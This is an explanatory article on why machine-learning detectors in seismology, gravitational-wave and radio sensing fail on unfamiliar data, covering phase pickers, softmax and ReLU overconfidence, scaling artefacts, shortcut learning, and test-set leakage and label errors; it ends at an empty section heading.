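# Out-of-distribution failures of machine learning in scientific sensing and monitoring

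## How a sensor record becomes a claim

Seismologists, radio astronomers and gravitational-wave physicists increasingly use machine learning to search the output of their instruments. A detector here is a model or program that classifies a stretch of sensor data as containing an event or not. Developers train it on recordings in which people have marked the events, adjusting its internal numbers until its output matches the marks. The range of signals, noise and instruments in those recordings is its training distribution, and an input unlike them is out-of-distribution (OOD). Detectors often do very well within the training distribution, but they also return answers for OOD inputs, and a wrong answer can have as high a score as a right one.

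Earthquake monitoring shows why people accept that risk. Small earthquakes vastly outnumber large ones, so a more sensitive method finds many more of them. In *Towards End-to-End Earthquake Monitoring Using a Multitask Deep Learning Model*, Zhu, Song and colleagues (2025) report 5 to 10 times as many catalogue entries as earlier methods gave. Each entry results from a chain of inferences, any of which can introduce an error, although it looks like a plain fact about an earthquake's size, place and time.

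### From moving ground to scores

A seismometer holds a heavy mass on a spring or hinge. When the ground moves, the housing moves with it, the mass lags behind, and sensors convert the relative motion between them into an electrical signal. According to *Seismometers*, a guide from the US geophysics consortium EarthScope, modern instruments record three components of motion (up-down, north-south and east-west). Many also include a digitiser with a GPS-synchronised clock and a radio, satellite or cellular link that transmits the data.

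At this stage the record supports only the weak claim that something changed. A detection by the traditional automatic method, which seismologists call STA/LTA, supports little more. The method divides the average energy in a short window by the average in a longer one and triggers when the ratio jumps, which a passing lorry can also cause.

A phase picker is a detector that produces a more specific claim, the times at which an earthquake's P and S waves reach a station. P waves squeeze and stretch the rock along their direction of travel, and the slower S waves shake it from side to side. PhaseNet, a neural network from Stanford, is among the most widely used pickers. Zhu and Beroza (2018) gathered 779,514 recordings of Northern California earthquakes on which analysts had marked both arrivals, trained PhaseNet on 623,054 of them and kept most of the rest for tuning and testing.

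The network processes one window of data at a time. *Evaluation of Seismic Artificial Intelligence with Uncertainty* (Myren, Parikh et al., 2025) describes the usual set-up, in which a window holds 3,001 samples on each of the three components, or 30 seconds at 100 samples per second. Software first subtracts each component's mean and divides by its standard deviation. This keeps the shape of the wave but removes its amplitude, so faint electronic hum and violent shaking end up with the same spread. Thorossian (2026), in *Physics-Aware Machine Learning for Seismic and Volcanic Signal Interpretation*, warns that the lost amplitude can matter for explosions and volcanic tremor.

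For every sample the network then computes three scores, one each for P wave, S wave and noise. The last step is a function called softmax:

$$s_P = \frac{e^{a_P}}{e^{a_P} + e^{a_S} + e^{a_N}}$$

Here $a_P$, $a_S$ and $a_N$ are the network's raw outputs for P wave, S wave and noise at one sample, and $s_P$ is the P score. The S and noise scores have the same denominator, with their own terms in the numerator. Raw outputs of 2 for P, 0 for S and 1 for noise become scores of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The three scores always add up to 1, so they can't all be near zero, even when the signal is none of these. Each score depends on only about 4 seconds of the 30-second window, according to *Which picker fits my data?* (Münchmeyer, Woollam and colleagues, 2021).

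A score between 0 and 1 can be read as a probability only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that scores match frequencies, so that about 90% of the cases scored 0.9 are right. People often read scores this way, but pickers are not reliably well calibrated. According to *Making phase-picking neural networks more consistent and interpretable* (2024), scores need not correspond to the reliability of the picks and can change considerably depending on how software divides the record into windows. A single score also conflates whether a wave arrived with exactly when it arrived. In *Divide and conquer*, Park, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) use a separate model for each.

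### Thresholds, and what counts as an error

Researchers have to choose the score at which a peak counts as a pick. Zhu and Beroza chose 0.5. *Earthquake Phase Association with Graph Neural Networks* (2022) used 0.1 for the same network, which let in many doubtful picks that a later step had to sort by comparing stations. Zhu and colleagues point out that a high threshold discards weak but coherent signals. For example, a wave that scores 0.4 at twenty stations produces no picks if the threshold is 0.5.

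Whether a threshold is any good depends on which errors one counts. Suppose a detector reads 10,000 windows, of which 100 contain an event:

| | Detector reports an event | Detector reports nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window contains an event | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Window contains no event | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

Recall is the share of real events that the detector finds, here 90 of 100, or 0.90. The false positive rate is the share of event-free windows that it reports as events: 99 of 9,900, or 0.01. Both figures sound good. Precision, the share of reported events that are real, is 90 of 189, or about 0.48, so more than half of the reports are false. Give the same detector 100 windows with events and 100 without, and it would make about one false report for every 90 true ones. Precision depends on how rare events are; recall and the false positive rate, in this example, do not. (Many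 papers also quote an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.)

The tolerable false positive rate depends on how seismically active the region is and how the stations are combined. Münchmeyer and colleagues suggest that a rate below 0.01 might be necessary in a quiet region with a simple method for combining stations, while 0.05 could be acceptable in an active region with a better method.

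On its own test data, PhaseNet had a precision of 0.939 and a recall of 0.857 for P waves. Zhu and Beroza tested it on recordings of known earthquakes and counted a pick as a false positive if it was more than 0.1 seconds from the analyst's. These figures measure how well the network times waves in a record that contains an earthquake. They don't include a false positive rate for the long stretches without earthquakes that make up most of a station's recording.

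Recall is hard to measure because nobody has a full list of the events that really happened. Researchers estimate it with an injection test, in which they add artificial signals to real recordings and count how many the detector finds.

### From a pick to a cause

A pick is a claim that a wave arrived at one station at a particular time. To claim that an event occurred, software has to find a place and time of origin that explain picks at several stations, a step seismologists call association. If an event starts at time $t_0$ and a P wave takes $\tau(h,s)$ seconds to travel from the source $h$ to station $s$, the pick at that station should fall close to $t_0 + \tau(h,s)$. The software leaves out picks that fit no common source. Association adds evidence from geometry and the speed of waves in rock, which no single station's scores contain.

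Identifying the type of event takes yet another kind of evidence. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna does this every day with data from a worldwide network of stations. Its computers produce lists of events within hours, and analysts then review every entry, which cuts the number worth further attention by about half. Software then compares the sizes of the waves, as the CTBTO explains in *Waveform data processing and analysis*. An earthquake near a station typically produces small P waves and large S waves, while an explosion usually does the reverse. Explosions also produce stronger body waves, which travel through the Earth's interior, compared with their surface waves than earthquakes do. Depth alone can rule out an explosion, since nobody can set off a bomb hundreds of kilometres underground.

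PhaseNet's scores do not distinguish earthquakes from explosions such as quarry blasts. The network has no category for explosions, and a P score of 0.99 would support the claim that a P wave arrived, but not that an earthquake produced it.

Seismic and acoustic waves cannot reliably show whether a confirmed explosion was nuclear. According to the CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, radionuclides can. These are radioactive particles and gases that can escape from a nuclear blast and drift to a monitoring station days or weeks later. Twelve days after North Korea's 2006 test, a station in Yellowknife, Canada, about 7,500 km away, detected radioactive xenon-133, according to Scoop's *Analysis Of The Announced DPRK Nuclear Test*. Saying who was responsible is a further step called attribution, the claim that a particular source, especially a person, state or other agent, caused a signal. The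 CTBTO leaves that final judgement to its member states.

A seismic record from 22 June 2020 has not led to an agreed claim about its cause. In February 2026 a US official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 explosion that day, 720 km away at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. He called it "a singular explosion" and said the data did not fit mining blasts, according to *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*, a Reuters report carried by The Annapurna Express. China denied the accusation, according to NDTV. In a CTBTO statement (2026), Robert Floyd, the head of the test-ban organisation, described two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. He said they were far below the roughly 500 tonnes of TNT at which his network can identify explosions, and that the data alone did not allow a confident assessment of their cause. Yeaw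 and Floyd agreed that seismic waves had arrived but differed on whether there had been one event or two. A better phase picker might help count the events, but it could not supply evidence that a nuclear test took place or that China was responsible.

A radio telescope records the power of radio waves from the sky at many frequencies over time. Astronomers searching for extraterrestrial technology look for signals confined to a very narrow band of frequencies. No known natural source produces such signals, but satellites, aircraft and phones produce them constantly. Astronomers call this human-made contamination radio-frequency interference (RFI).

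Gravitational-wave detectors, such as those of LIGO in the United States, send laser light along two perpendicular arms, each kilometres long, and measure changes in the arms' relative length that are much smaller than a proton. Colliding black holes cause such changes, but so do glitches, which are short disturbances from the instrument or its surroundings. Physicists therefore check whether widely separated detectors recorded the same wave at nearly the same time.

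### Four ways to leave the training distribution

PhaseNet's original training distribution consists of earthquakes in Northern California, recorded by the mix of seismometers in use there, and the noise surrounding those earthquakes. An input can fall outside this distribution because of unfamiliar conditions, events, noise or equipment, or a combination of these.

The best-documented case is a familiar event recorded under new conditions. Waves from an earthquake thousands of kilometres away, for example, arrive with lower frequencies and a different shape than those from a nearby one. In *Evaluating PhaseNet on Teleseismic Data with MsPASS*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the Northern California version of PhaseNet on recordings of such distant earthquakes from USArray, a grid of more than 400 stations that moved across the United States. Its P-wave recall was 0.041, compared with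 0.345 for the same architecture trained from scratch on USArray data. The original model's errors were mostly missed P waves. It made few picks, but 60% of them were correct, compared with 40% for the retrained model.

Distance probably explains much of the drop, but not all of it. The USArray recordings had 40 samples per second where the original training data had 100, and two of the three input channels contained only zeros. The 0.1-second tolerance is also strict for distant earthquakes, whose waves often begin gradually. Münchmeyer and colleagues kept 100 samples per second and three components, and found that models trained on nearby earthquakes performed only slightly worse in other regions but failed on distant earthquakes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, none of these models scored above 0.75 at detecting events in one dataset of mainly distant earthquakes, while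 models trained on the same kind of data scored 0.85 to 0.99.

Volcanic tremor is a new kind of event for a phase picker such as PhaseNet. It can last for minutes or hours, as Thorossian notes, and often has no clear beginning or end. PhaseNet was trained to find the sharp arrivals of P and S waves, and it divides its score among P, S and noise for any signal. "Noise" would be the least bad label for tremor, but a volcano observatory would then miss the activity it was monitoring for.

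New noise can cause the opposite error, a report of an event that did not happen. Underwater microphones used to detect explosions also record icebergs, whale song and the airguns that oil and gas companies fire to survey the seabed, all of which the CTBTO classifies as noise. A detector trained only on recordings from waters without airguns may label a survey ship's airgun shots as explosions, if that is its closest category for a loud, abrupt, man-made sound.

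Instruments and data links also fail. Thorossian lists gaps, clipped waveforms (where the motion exceeded what the sensor could record), timing errors and transmission glitches, and rodents have eaten the CTBTO's cables. Such faults do not always make a model fail. Zhu and Beroza show heavily clipped records on which PhaseNet still found the S wave. A timing error is in some ways worse than clipping, because the waveform looks normal. The picker can mark the right point on the trace with a high score, but the arrival time it reports will still be wrong by the station's clock error.

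## Why models are confident about inputs they have never seen

A detector receives volcanic tremor, an airgun shot and the output of a failing sensor as lists of numbers, and it converts any such list into scores. Those scores can be high even when the training data contained nothing similar, for several reasons. Some come from the arithmetic inside nearly every neural network. Others come from choices researchers made when they scaled the data or wrote the labels.

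### Forced choice

Softmax, the last step in PhaseNet, divides the exponential of each raw output by the sum of all the exponentials. If three classes have raw outputs of 2, 0 and −1, the exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 0.37. These add up to 8.76, so the first class scores 7.39/8.76, or 0.84. Multiplying every raw output by five gives 10, 0 and −5, which raises the first score to 0.99995, even though the order of the classes is the same and the input may fit the first class no better.

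Softmax also discards the overall level of the raw outputs, because only the differences between them affect the result. Raw outputs of −10, −12 and −13 give the first class 0.84 again. If very negative values meant that the input matched none of the classes, softmax would lose that information. For this reason, the energy score, one way of flagging unfamiliar inputs, uses the raw outputs directly.

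PhaseNet learned its noise class from examples, just as it learned P and S waves, so the class is not a general option for "none of these". Zhu and Beroza expect PhaseNet to handle irregular noise only to the extent that the training set contains it. Detectors with a single output have the same limitation. They usually end in a sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-a})$, which equals a two-class softmax with the second raw output fixed at 0. A low score from such a detector means that the input is more like the noise examples than the event examples, which can be true even of an input unlike both.

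### Far from the training data

Raw outputs can become very large when the input does. PhaseNet and many other detectors use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that multiplying almost any input to a ReLU classifier by a larger and larger number makes the score of one class approach 1.

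The proof is short. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within a region, each ReLU either passes its input through or outputs zero, so the whole network reduces to a linear formula, and the raw output for class $k$ is $v_k \cdot x + b_k$ with fixed $v_k$ and $b_k$. Multiplying an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$ traces a straight path away from the origin. Because the regions are convex, the path can't leave one and re-enter it later, and because their number is finite, the path must eventually stay in one region for good. From there on, the score of the leading class is

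$$s_k = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq k} e^{\alpha (v_j - v_k)\cdot x \,+\, b_j - b_k}}$$

Class $k$ leads because $v_k \cdot x$ is larger than $v_j \cdot x$ for every other class. Each exponent therefore falls without limit as $\alpha$ grows, the sum shrinks to zero and the score approaches 1. In the worked example, if the offsets $b$ are zero, making $\alpha$ five times larger turns 2, 0 and −1 into 10, 0 and −5. The theorem fails only where two classes have identical $v$, which Hein and colleagues consider hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.

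Dividing the raw outputs by a constant before softmax, a common remedy for overconfidence, does not help, because the score still reaches the same level once the input is large enough. Using a radial basis function network, whose outputs fade with distance from stored points, helps. Hein and colleagues also proved that such networks give all classes nearly equal scores far from the training data.

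The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, and real ones often can't. No pixel can be brighter than white, for example, so the theorem does not directly apply to images. Hein and colleagues therefore tested four image classifiers on noise:

| Training images | Mean top score on normal test images | Mean top score on noise images | Median multiplier needed for a score of 99.9% | Share still above 95% after clipping |
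|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.991 | 0.463 | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.980 | 0.720 | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| Objects, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 0.949 | 0.825 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| Objects, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 0.751 | 0.614 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

The noise images in the third column were smoothed mixtures of shuffled training images and random pixels. For the last two columns, the researchers multiplied the pixel values of random images until the top score reached 99.9%, then clipped them back to the permitted range. All four classifiers were less confident about ordinary noise than about real images, although an average of 0.825 is still high for images of noise. Nearly all the clipped images kept scores above 95%, but they are unusual images, since clipping after a multiplier of 28 turns about 96% of the pixels pure white. Classifiers can therefore make confident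 errors within the permitted range, but how often they do depends on which unusual inputs they receive.

The theorem is even less informative about a phase picker. If software standardises a window of 3,001 samples on three components, the squares of the values always add up to 9,003 (unless a channel is dead), regardless of how the ground moved. Every input therefore has the same overall size, and amplifying the record a thousandfold makes no difference to the network.

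Some gravitational-wave networks are more exposed to this problem. Gebhard, Kilbertus and colleagues (2019), in *Convolutional neural networks*, scaled all inputs with constants computed once from the training data, so a glitch a hundred times larger than the training noise is still a hundred times larger after scaling. Their network consists of ReLU layers followed by a sigmoid, so the same argument suggests that its score will generally move towards 0 or 1 as a glitch of a given shape gets louder.

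### When strange inputs get an average answer

Networks are not always confident about unfamiliar inputs. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) compared networks' outputs on familiar and shifted data, such as noisy photographs, sketches and unfamiliar product reviews, across eight datasets. They measured how much each test set differed from the training data by training a small separate model to tell the two apart. The more a test set differed, the closer the outputs tended to be to a constant, which was roughly the best answer a network could give without using its input. For a classifier, that answer is the share of each class among the training labels.

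Kang and colleagues traced this to the later layers, where unfamiliar inputs overlap less with the patterns stored in the network's weights. The signal shrinks from layer to layer until the network's built-in constants dominate the output. This is consistent with the ReLU theorem, because the theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit and most of these test inputs were of ordinary size. They also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which someone has optimised to mislead a network.

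For a phase picker, the average label is almost entirely "noise". PhaseNet's label for a P wave is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds. If the curve peaks at 1, its area is about 0.25 seconds, or 0.8% of a 30-second window. The average label is therefore about 0.008 for P, the same for S and 0.98 for noise. A picker that drifted towards those values would miss unfamiliar earthquakes without warning rather than report false ones.

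PhaseNet missed many P waves in the USArray recordings of distant earthquakes, which fits this pattern. But Kang and colleagues did not test sensor data, and the misses could have other causes.

### Quiet noise at full size

PhaseNet divides by the standard deviation, but some pickers divide by the largest value. *P-wave arrival picking and first-motion polarity determination with deep learning* (2018) does this to suppress the effects of magnitude and distance. It borrows the idea from image recognition, where brightness has a fixed range. *PickBlue* (2023), a picker for seismometers on the ocean floor, divides each component by its own maximum.

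These scaling methods let one network handle small and large earthquakes, near and far, but they also enlarge noise, especially tiny artefacts. Suppose a very quiet channel reads 0 throughout a 30-second window, except for 0.3 seconds in which it reads 1, the smallest step the digitiser can record. The standard deviation is about 0.1, so after scaling the step is about ten standard deviations high. An analyst would dismiss the step in its original units, but the network receives it as a large, abrupt pulse.

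In PhaseNet's training data, noise always appeared in the same window as an earthquake. Suppose shaking ten times stronger than the noise fills half of a window. The standard deviation of the whole window is then about seven times that of the noise, so after scaling the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.14. In continuous monitoring, most windows contain no earthquake, and the same noise has a standard deviation of 1 after scaling. The network therefore receives background noise about seven times larger than in that training example.

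Zhu and Beroza deliberately included many faint earthquakes, so PhaseNet's training data had some examples of noise at nearly full size. Scaling also preserves the shape of the record, which may be enough to tell many kinds of noise from a wave. Even the traditional STA/LTA method ignores absolute amplitude. Developers can't work out the number of false picks by arithmetic alone, so they have to count them on long recordings without earthquakes.

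Scaling can also hide events. If a small earthquake shares a window with one a hundred times larger, the larger one sets the standard deviation and the small one's waves almost vanish. Once the window moves past the large earthquake, the same waves can become prominent.

### What a picker's score measures

Even for a familiar earthquake, the height of a peak in a picker's output does not have a simple meaning. Zhu and Beroza trained PhaseNet to reproduce a bell curve around each arrival time, because analysts' marks contain errors and because a curve gives the network more samples to learn from than a single point would.The following simplified calculation shows how doubt about a wave's existence and doubt about its timing both lower the resulting peak. Suppose that a wave is present with probability $p$, and that analysts' marks on similar records scatter around the arrival with a standard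 deviation of $\sigma$ seconds. The loss function that Zhu and Beroza used treats each sample separately, so the network does best by returning the average of the possible labels. If the scatter follows a normal distribution, that average peaks at

$$h = p \times \frac{0.1}{\sqrt{0.1^2 + \sigma^2}}$$

If there is a 50% chance that the wave exists but no doubt about its timing, the peak score is 0.5. If the wave certainly exists but the marks scatter by 0.17 seconds, the peak score is also 0.5. A user who sees only the score can't tell whether to doubt the wave itself or only its timing.

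In *Divide and conquer*, Park and colleagues conclude that peak height represents neither the probability that a wave exists nor the probability that its time is right. They instead use two models, a classifier with calibrated scores and a timing model that assigns a probability to each possible arrival time. Those probabilities must add up to 1, so the timing model would return a time even for pure noise. It is therefore useful only once the classifier has established that there is probably a wave.

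Park, Stevens and Delbridge (2026), in *Predictive Distributions as a Data-Driven Indicator for Phase-Pick Confidence*, examined the spread of these timing probabilities on data from the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network. The spread was wider for picks that were harder to make, even though the training data did not identify difficult records. When the researchers altered the training labels, the predictions reproduced the bias and variability of the new labels. The spread therefore partly reflects how consistently analysts marked similar records, so a narrow spread is weak evidence that a pick is reliable when the record is unlike any they marked.

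#### Moving the window

Scores also depend on how software divides the record into windows, so the same data can yield different sets of picks, as Park, Beroza and Ellsworth (2022) warn in *Caution*.

One likely reason is how networks like PhaseNet compress a record. PhaseNet does this in four stages, each keeping only one position in four, so different positions are kept if the window starts one sample later. *Making phase-picking neural networks more consistent and interpretable* adds a filter that smooths the signal before the network discards positions, and trains the network on systematically shifted copies of each waveform. On recordings of the 2019 earthquakes near Ridgecrest, California, these changes made the scores much more consistent, and the scores rose with the strength of the wave relative to the noise. Users can't rely on that relationship in the original scores, so they can't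 assume that a higher threshold will mainly remove bad picks.

*Test-Time Augmentations and Quality Controls for Improving Regional Seismic Phase Picking* (2025) ran PhaseNet and another picker, PickNet, on recordings shifted by up to 1.5 seconds and averaged the results. This barely changed the timing errors, and the paper suggests that shifts during training had already made the models insensitive to shifted inputs. But the test took the highest point in each window as the pick, however low it was, so the timing errors would not reveal a peak that stayed in place while its height crossed a threshold. In routine monitoring, the threshold determines whether there is a pick at all.

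#### Clear waves with middling scores

Some S waves that look obvious to an analyst score below a phase picker's detection threshold. In *Recovering Sub-Threshold S-Wave Arrivals in Deep Learning Phase Pickers via Shape-Aware Loss*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained PhaseNet on INSTANCE, an Italian dataset, and found a dense band of S-wave peaks at about 0.5, below their threshold of 0.7. Many of these peaks were within 0.1 seconds of the analyst's mark.

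Huang and colleagues identify three causes that act together. S-wave arrival times are uncertain, especially for distant earthquakes, where the wave is drawn out and analysts mark its arrival less accurately. The network tends to place its peaks at sharp jumps in amplitude, which often come after the true start of the S wave. And because the loss function treats every sample separately, training lowers a misplaced peak rather than shifting it in time. To test this explanation, they removed the network and optimised a curve directly against labels whose positions varied. Greater variation alone flattened the peak, as the formula above predicts. Adding a systematic bias to the label positions also shifted it.

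Their remedy is a second network that learns to distinguish real labels from PhaseNet's output, which pushes PhaseNet towards full-height bell curves. The number of S-wave peaks that were both above 0.7 and within 0.1 seconds of the mark rose by 64%. Part of that gain depends on the threshold, since lowering it to 0.45 would also have recovered many of the accurate peaks, at the risk of more false picks. The new method also raised badly timed peaks. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the flattened peak was a valid probabilistic answer. A picker that always produces a tall peak finds more waves, but its scores carry less information about uncertainty.

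Scores can also carry information that the network wasn't trained to provide. Since explosions often produce weak S waves, the gap between the P and S scores can help identify them. According to *Differential Seismic Phase Detection Probability as a Potential Discriminant* (2025), this gap, measured at three or more stations, can separate explosions from earthquakes about as accurately as the usual ratio of wave amplitudes, depending on the picker and its training data. Huang and colleagues' results suggest a reason to interpret the gap with care, since a low S score at a distant station could come from a weak S wave or from a strong one whose start is hard to time.

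### Features that worked in training

Training adjusts a network until its outputs match the labels, using any feature of the data that helps. Shortcut learning is the use of a feature that predicts the labels in the training data but that the developers did not intend the network to rely on. A mild example is the jump in amplitude, where Huang and colleagues' S-wave peaks tended to appear. P waves usually begin with a jump, so a jump is a good indicator of a P wave, but it is a less reliable indicator of an S wave. Many kinds of glitch also begin with a jump. Shortcuts can be hard to notice because they work on test data that resemble the training data. For example, one radio detector, discussed in the next section, performed well without using half of its evidence.

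In 2019 Gebhard and colleagues tried to find out what a gravitational-wave network had learned. They had trained it on simulated black-hole mergers added to real noise from the two LIGO detectors. It worked well by ordinary standards. In tests it found about 89% of the simulated signals, with a false positive every 19.5 minutes on average. It also found ten of the eleven real events in the catalogue of the time, including some from a later observing run than the training noise. It missed the catalogue's only neutron-star merger, a type of event absent from its training data.

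They then reversed the training procedure, keeping the network fixed and changing its input. They started with three seconds of pure noise and chose a target output, a detection lasting a tenth of a second. An optimiser changed the noise in 256 small steps, each of which brought the network's output closer to the target. Subtracting the original noise from the result left the "signal" that had produced the detection. If the network had responded only to gravitational waves, this difference should have looked like one, with an oscillation that grows faster and stronger until the black holes merge.

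Some of the successful inputs resembled a gravitational wave, but others had no visible resemblance to one, and some differed only slightly from the original noise. The researchers then imposed conditions that no real signal would meet. They allowed only positive values, set the data to zero for a quarter of a second around the supposed event, or kept the whole input close to zero. In all three cases, the optimiser found inputs that the network scored as detections with high confidence.

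Gebhard and colleagues accept that the inputs made under these conditions might never occur in a real detector. The slightly altered noise worried them more. However, an optimiser searches for rare failures, and a network can have many inputs of this kind that almost never occur by chance. The false positive rate on real noise already includes any that occurred in the test recordings, but it can't include those in later noise, and LIGO's noise changes from hour to hour. Gebhard and colleagues left it to future research to determine how often such inputs would arise.

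Later work suggests that adversarial inputs, including the ones Gebhard and colleagues made, are a poor guide to how networks treat unfamiliar data in general. Kang and colleagues found that outputs usually drift towards the average answer as inputs become stranger, but that adversarial inputs are an exception. Hein and colleagues had already seen a similar contrast in images. On ordinary noise images, the average top score of each of their four classifiers was between 0.46 and 0.83. After an optimiser had changed each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average was 1.000 for all four.

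Researchers can also look for shortcuts without inventing inputs. *Explainable AI for microseismic event detection* (2025) applied SHAP, which estimates how much each part of an input contributed to a score, to PhaseNet. Vertical motion contributed most to P scores and horizontal motion to S scores, as expected from how these waves usually shake the ground at a station. In windows of noise, the average contributions were only 0.06 for P and 0.02 for S.

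That is evidence against the crudest kind of shortcut, in which the network does not use the physically relevant component. It does not show which features of that component affect the network's output. A sharp glitch on the vertical channel could raise the P score in the same way as a real P wave.

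## Testing a detector on signals and noise it was not trained on

SHAP can show which component of a record raised a PhaseNet score, but not how the network would respond to a glitch unlike any in its training data. The direct way to find out is to test the network on such a glitch. Most published performance figures come from recordings that developers set aside from the training dataset, so they measure how a detector handles data similar to its training data.

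In a fuller test, researchers keep near-copies of training records out of the test set, try a dataset from somewhere else, and add unfamiliar signals and unfamiliar noise to real recordings. They fix the threshold and the definition of success before seeing any results. They train the detector more than once to find out how much of any difference in results is due to chance.

### Keeping near-copies out of the test set

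INSTANCE, the Italian dataset, contains about 824,000 recordings of about 54,000 earthquakes, or roughly 15 per earthquake. If a researcher divides the recordings at random, many earthquakes will be in both the training set and the test set. The network can then do well on waves that are nearly identical to ones it was trained on, a problem known as data leakage. Keeping all the recordings of each earthquake in the same set removes the worst of the leakage. But as Myren and colleagues point out, waveforms can also resemble each other because they come from similar sources, follow similar paths or reach neighbouring stations.

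Myren and colleagues therefore split INSTANCE by location. They used k-means, an algorithm that groups points around a chosen number of centres, to sort the earthquakes into 20 geographic clusters. Noise has no source location, so they assigned each noise recording to a cluster by the station that recorded it. They used the 12 central clusters for training and tuning, and the four northernmost and four southernmost for testing. The test set contained 49,516 earthquake recordings and 5,644 noise recordings.

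Myren and colleagues call the test regions "semi-out-of-distribution", which is fair because the earthquakes are in new places but the records come from the same national dataset, made with much the same equipment and labelling habits. A good result suggests that a picker will work in a neighbouring region, but not that it will work with a new sensor or a new kind of noise. They also list other ways to divide the data, including by time, network and instrument type. For a detector that will run for years, holding out the most recent period probably comes closest to how people will use it.

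No way of splitting a dataset into training and test sets, even by region, can expose a flaw that every record shares. In a dataset from the US National Earthquake Information Center (NEIC), the marked wave always arrives at the same position in the 60-second window. EQTransformer, a picker that uses the whole window, can get the arrival time right by always giving that position. It had exceptionally small timing errors on this dataset, and Münchmeyer and colleagues excluded the result. PhaseNet could not do this because each of its scores depends on only about 4 seconds of data. The problem showed up on other datasets, where EQTransformer trained on the NEIC data did considerably worse than other models trained on it.

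### Trying a foreign dataset

A 2021 comparison by Münchmeyer and colleagues is still a good example of how to run this test. They trained six deep-learning models on each of eight datasets, then applied each trained model to the other datasets. Six datasets contained earthquakes at local or regional distances, and two contained mostly distant ones. The tasks were to detect an event in a 30-second window, to tell P waves from S waves, and to time an arrival.

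When the training and test data came from the same dataset, five of the six models had average detection scores between 0.943 and 0.964 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The sixth, a small network called BasicPhaseAE, averaged 0.771. Scores were only slightly lower when models were trained on one regional dataset and tested on another. PhaseNet averaged 0.947, EQTransformer 0.941, and two other networks, GPD and DPP, 0.937 and 0.934. These cross-dataset averages leave out two training datasets that transferred poorly, one small and one with inaccurate arrival times. The serious failures occurred when models trained on regional earthquakes were tested on distant ones.

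A model can score well on detection but still have poor timing. In new regions, all the models made more large timing errors (over 0.45 seconds for regional earthquakes). The share of picks with these errors often reached 10%, even for datasets on which the models otherwise did well.

Some of these errors may reflect differences between analysts. Models trained on the NEIC data picked P waves too early on GEOFON, the other dataset of mainly distant earthquakes, while models trained on GEOFON picked too late on the NEIC data. Münchmeyer and colleagues conclude that the two agencies judge the start of a wave differently. The error measured on a dataset from another source therefore includes both the model's mistakes and the disagreement between analysts, and we can't tell from the total how much comes from each.

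The comparison also included a classical picker, the Baer-Kradolfer method from 1987, for timing P waves. For most picks, its errors were as small as those of the best networks, but it made large errors more often. It also tended to pick late, since it can't respond until the wave's energy has arrived. On clear records, a well-tuned classical picker was competitive, so it is a useful baseline for judging whether a network is worth the effort.

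Foreign datasets usually differ from the training data in several ways at once. When Ma and colleagues ran PhaseNet on distant earthquakes, the sampling rate and the number of working channels changed along with the distance. Münchmeyer and colleagues isolated one cause. They suspected the low frequencies of distant waves, so they gave the regional models the same records at 20 or 40 samples per second instead of 100. The networks do not receive the sampling rate as input, so a slow wave with fewer samples looks like a faster one. The best detection score on GEOFON rose from no more than 0.75 to 0.908. This is strong evidence that frequency caused much of the failure, although EQTransformer trained on GEOFON scored higher, at 0.986.

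A picker installed in a new region would probably perform a little worse than these results suggest. Münchmeyer and colleagues used labelled data from the target dataset to choose among models trained with different settings, and to set thresholds where the task needed one. Someone without labelled data can do neither. The researchers also tested the models on preselected windows rather than continuous recordings, where false positives matter far more.

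### Errors in the labels

A test also depends on correct labels. Aguilar Suarez and Beroza (2025), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Seismological Machine Learning Datasets*, checked about 8.6 million examples from eight datasets. To flag possible errors, they ran PhaseNet and EQTransformer on the waveforms and compared the existing labels with the picks on which both models agreed. They then inspected samples of the flagged records by eye and adjusted their criteria.

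The most common error by far was an additional earthquake that nobody had marked, sometimes as many as ten in one record. Some records labelled as noise also contained earthquakes. Aguilar Suarez and Beroza also found marks seconds away from the real arrival and marks on records with no visible earthquake, but they had no reliable way to count these automatically.

The average error rate was 3.9%. The rate for unmarked earthquakes ranged from 0.01% in STEAD, a dataset compiled at Stanford, to 7.98% in INSTANCE. The 3.9% average gives a dataset of 13,400 examples the same weight as one with 4.1 million. When all the examples are pooled, about 5.5% contain unmarked earthquakes.

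Errors of this size can distort a test. In INSTANCE, 2,549 of the 132,288 noise records contained earthquakes. A perfect detector would report all of them, and the test would count them as false positives, giving a false positive rate of 0.019. That is nearly twice the 0.01 that Münchmeyer and colleagues suggest may be necessary in a quiet region. Measuring rates that low requires cleaning the noise records first.

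Using models to check labels has weaknesses. The two pickers flagged 458 noise records in a Texas dataset, but a manual check found clear earthquakes in only 16. An earthquake that either picker misses is not counted, which is one reason Aguilar Suarez and Beroza regard their rates as lower bounds. EQTransformer was also originally trained on STEAD, so its agreement with STEAD's labels is weak evidence that those labels are right. Aguilar Suarez and Beroza acknowledge this kind of bias but attribute STEAD's low rate mainly to careful quality control.

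They also state that deep-learning models miss about 10% of arrivals, so machine-learning catalogues omit up to 10% of the earthquakes in routine catalogues. The figure comes from a separate comparison with the US Geological Survey's catalogue, and they had not yet published that comparison. Without the details, readers can't tell how much the figure depends on the choice of model, threshold or region. If it is correct, a machine-learning catalogue could be several times longer than the routine one and still lack a tenth of the earthquakes in the routine one. A developer can do a similar check by counting how many earthquakes in an independent catalogue the new detector misses.

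### Injecting unfamiliar signals

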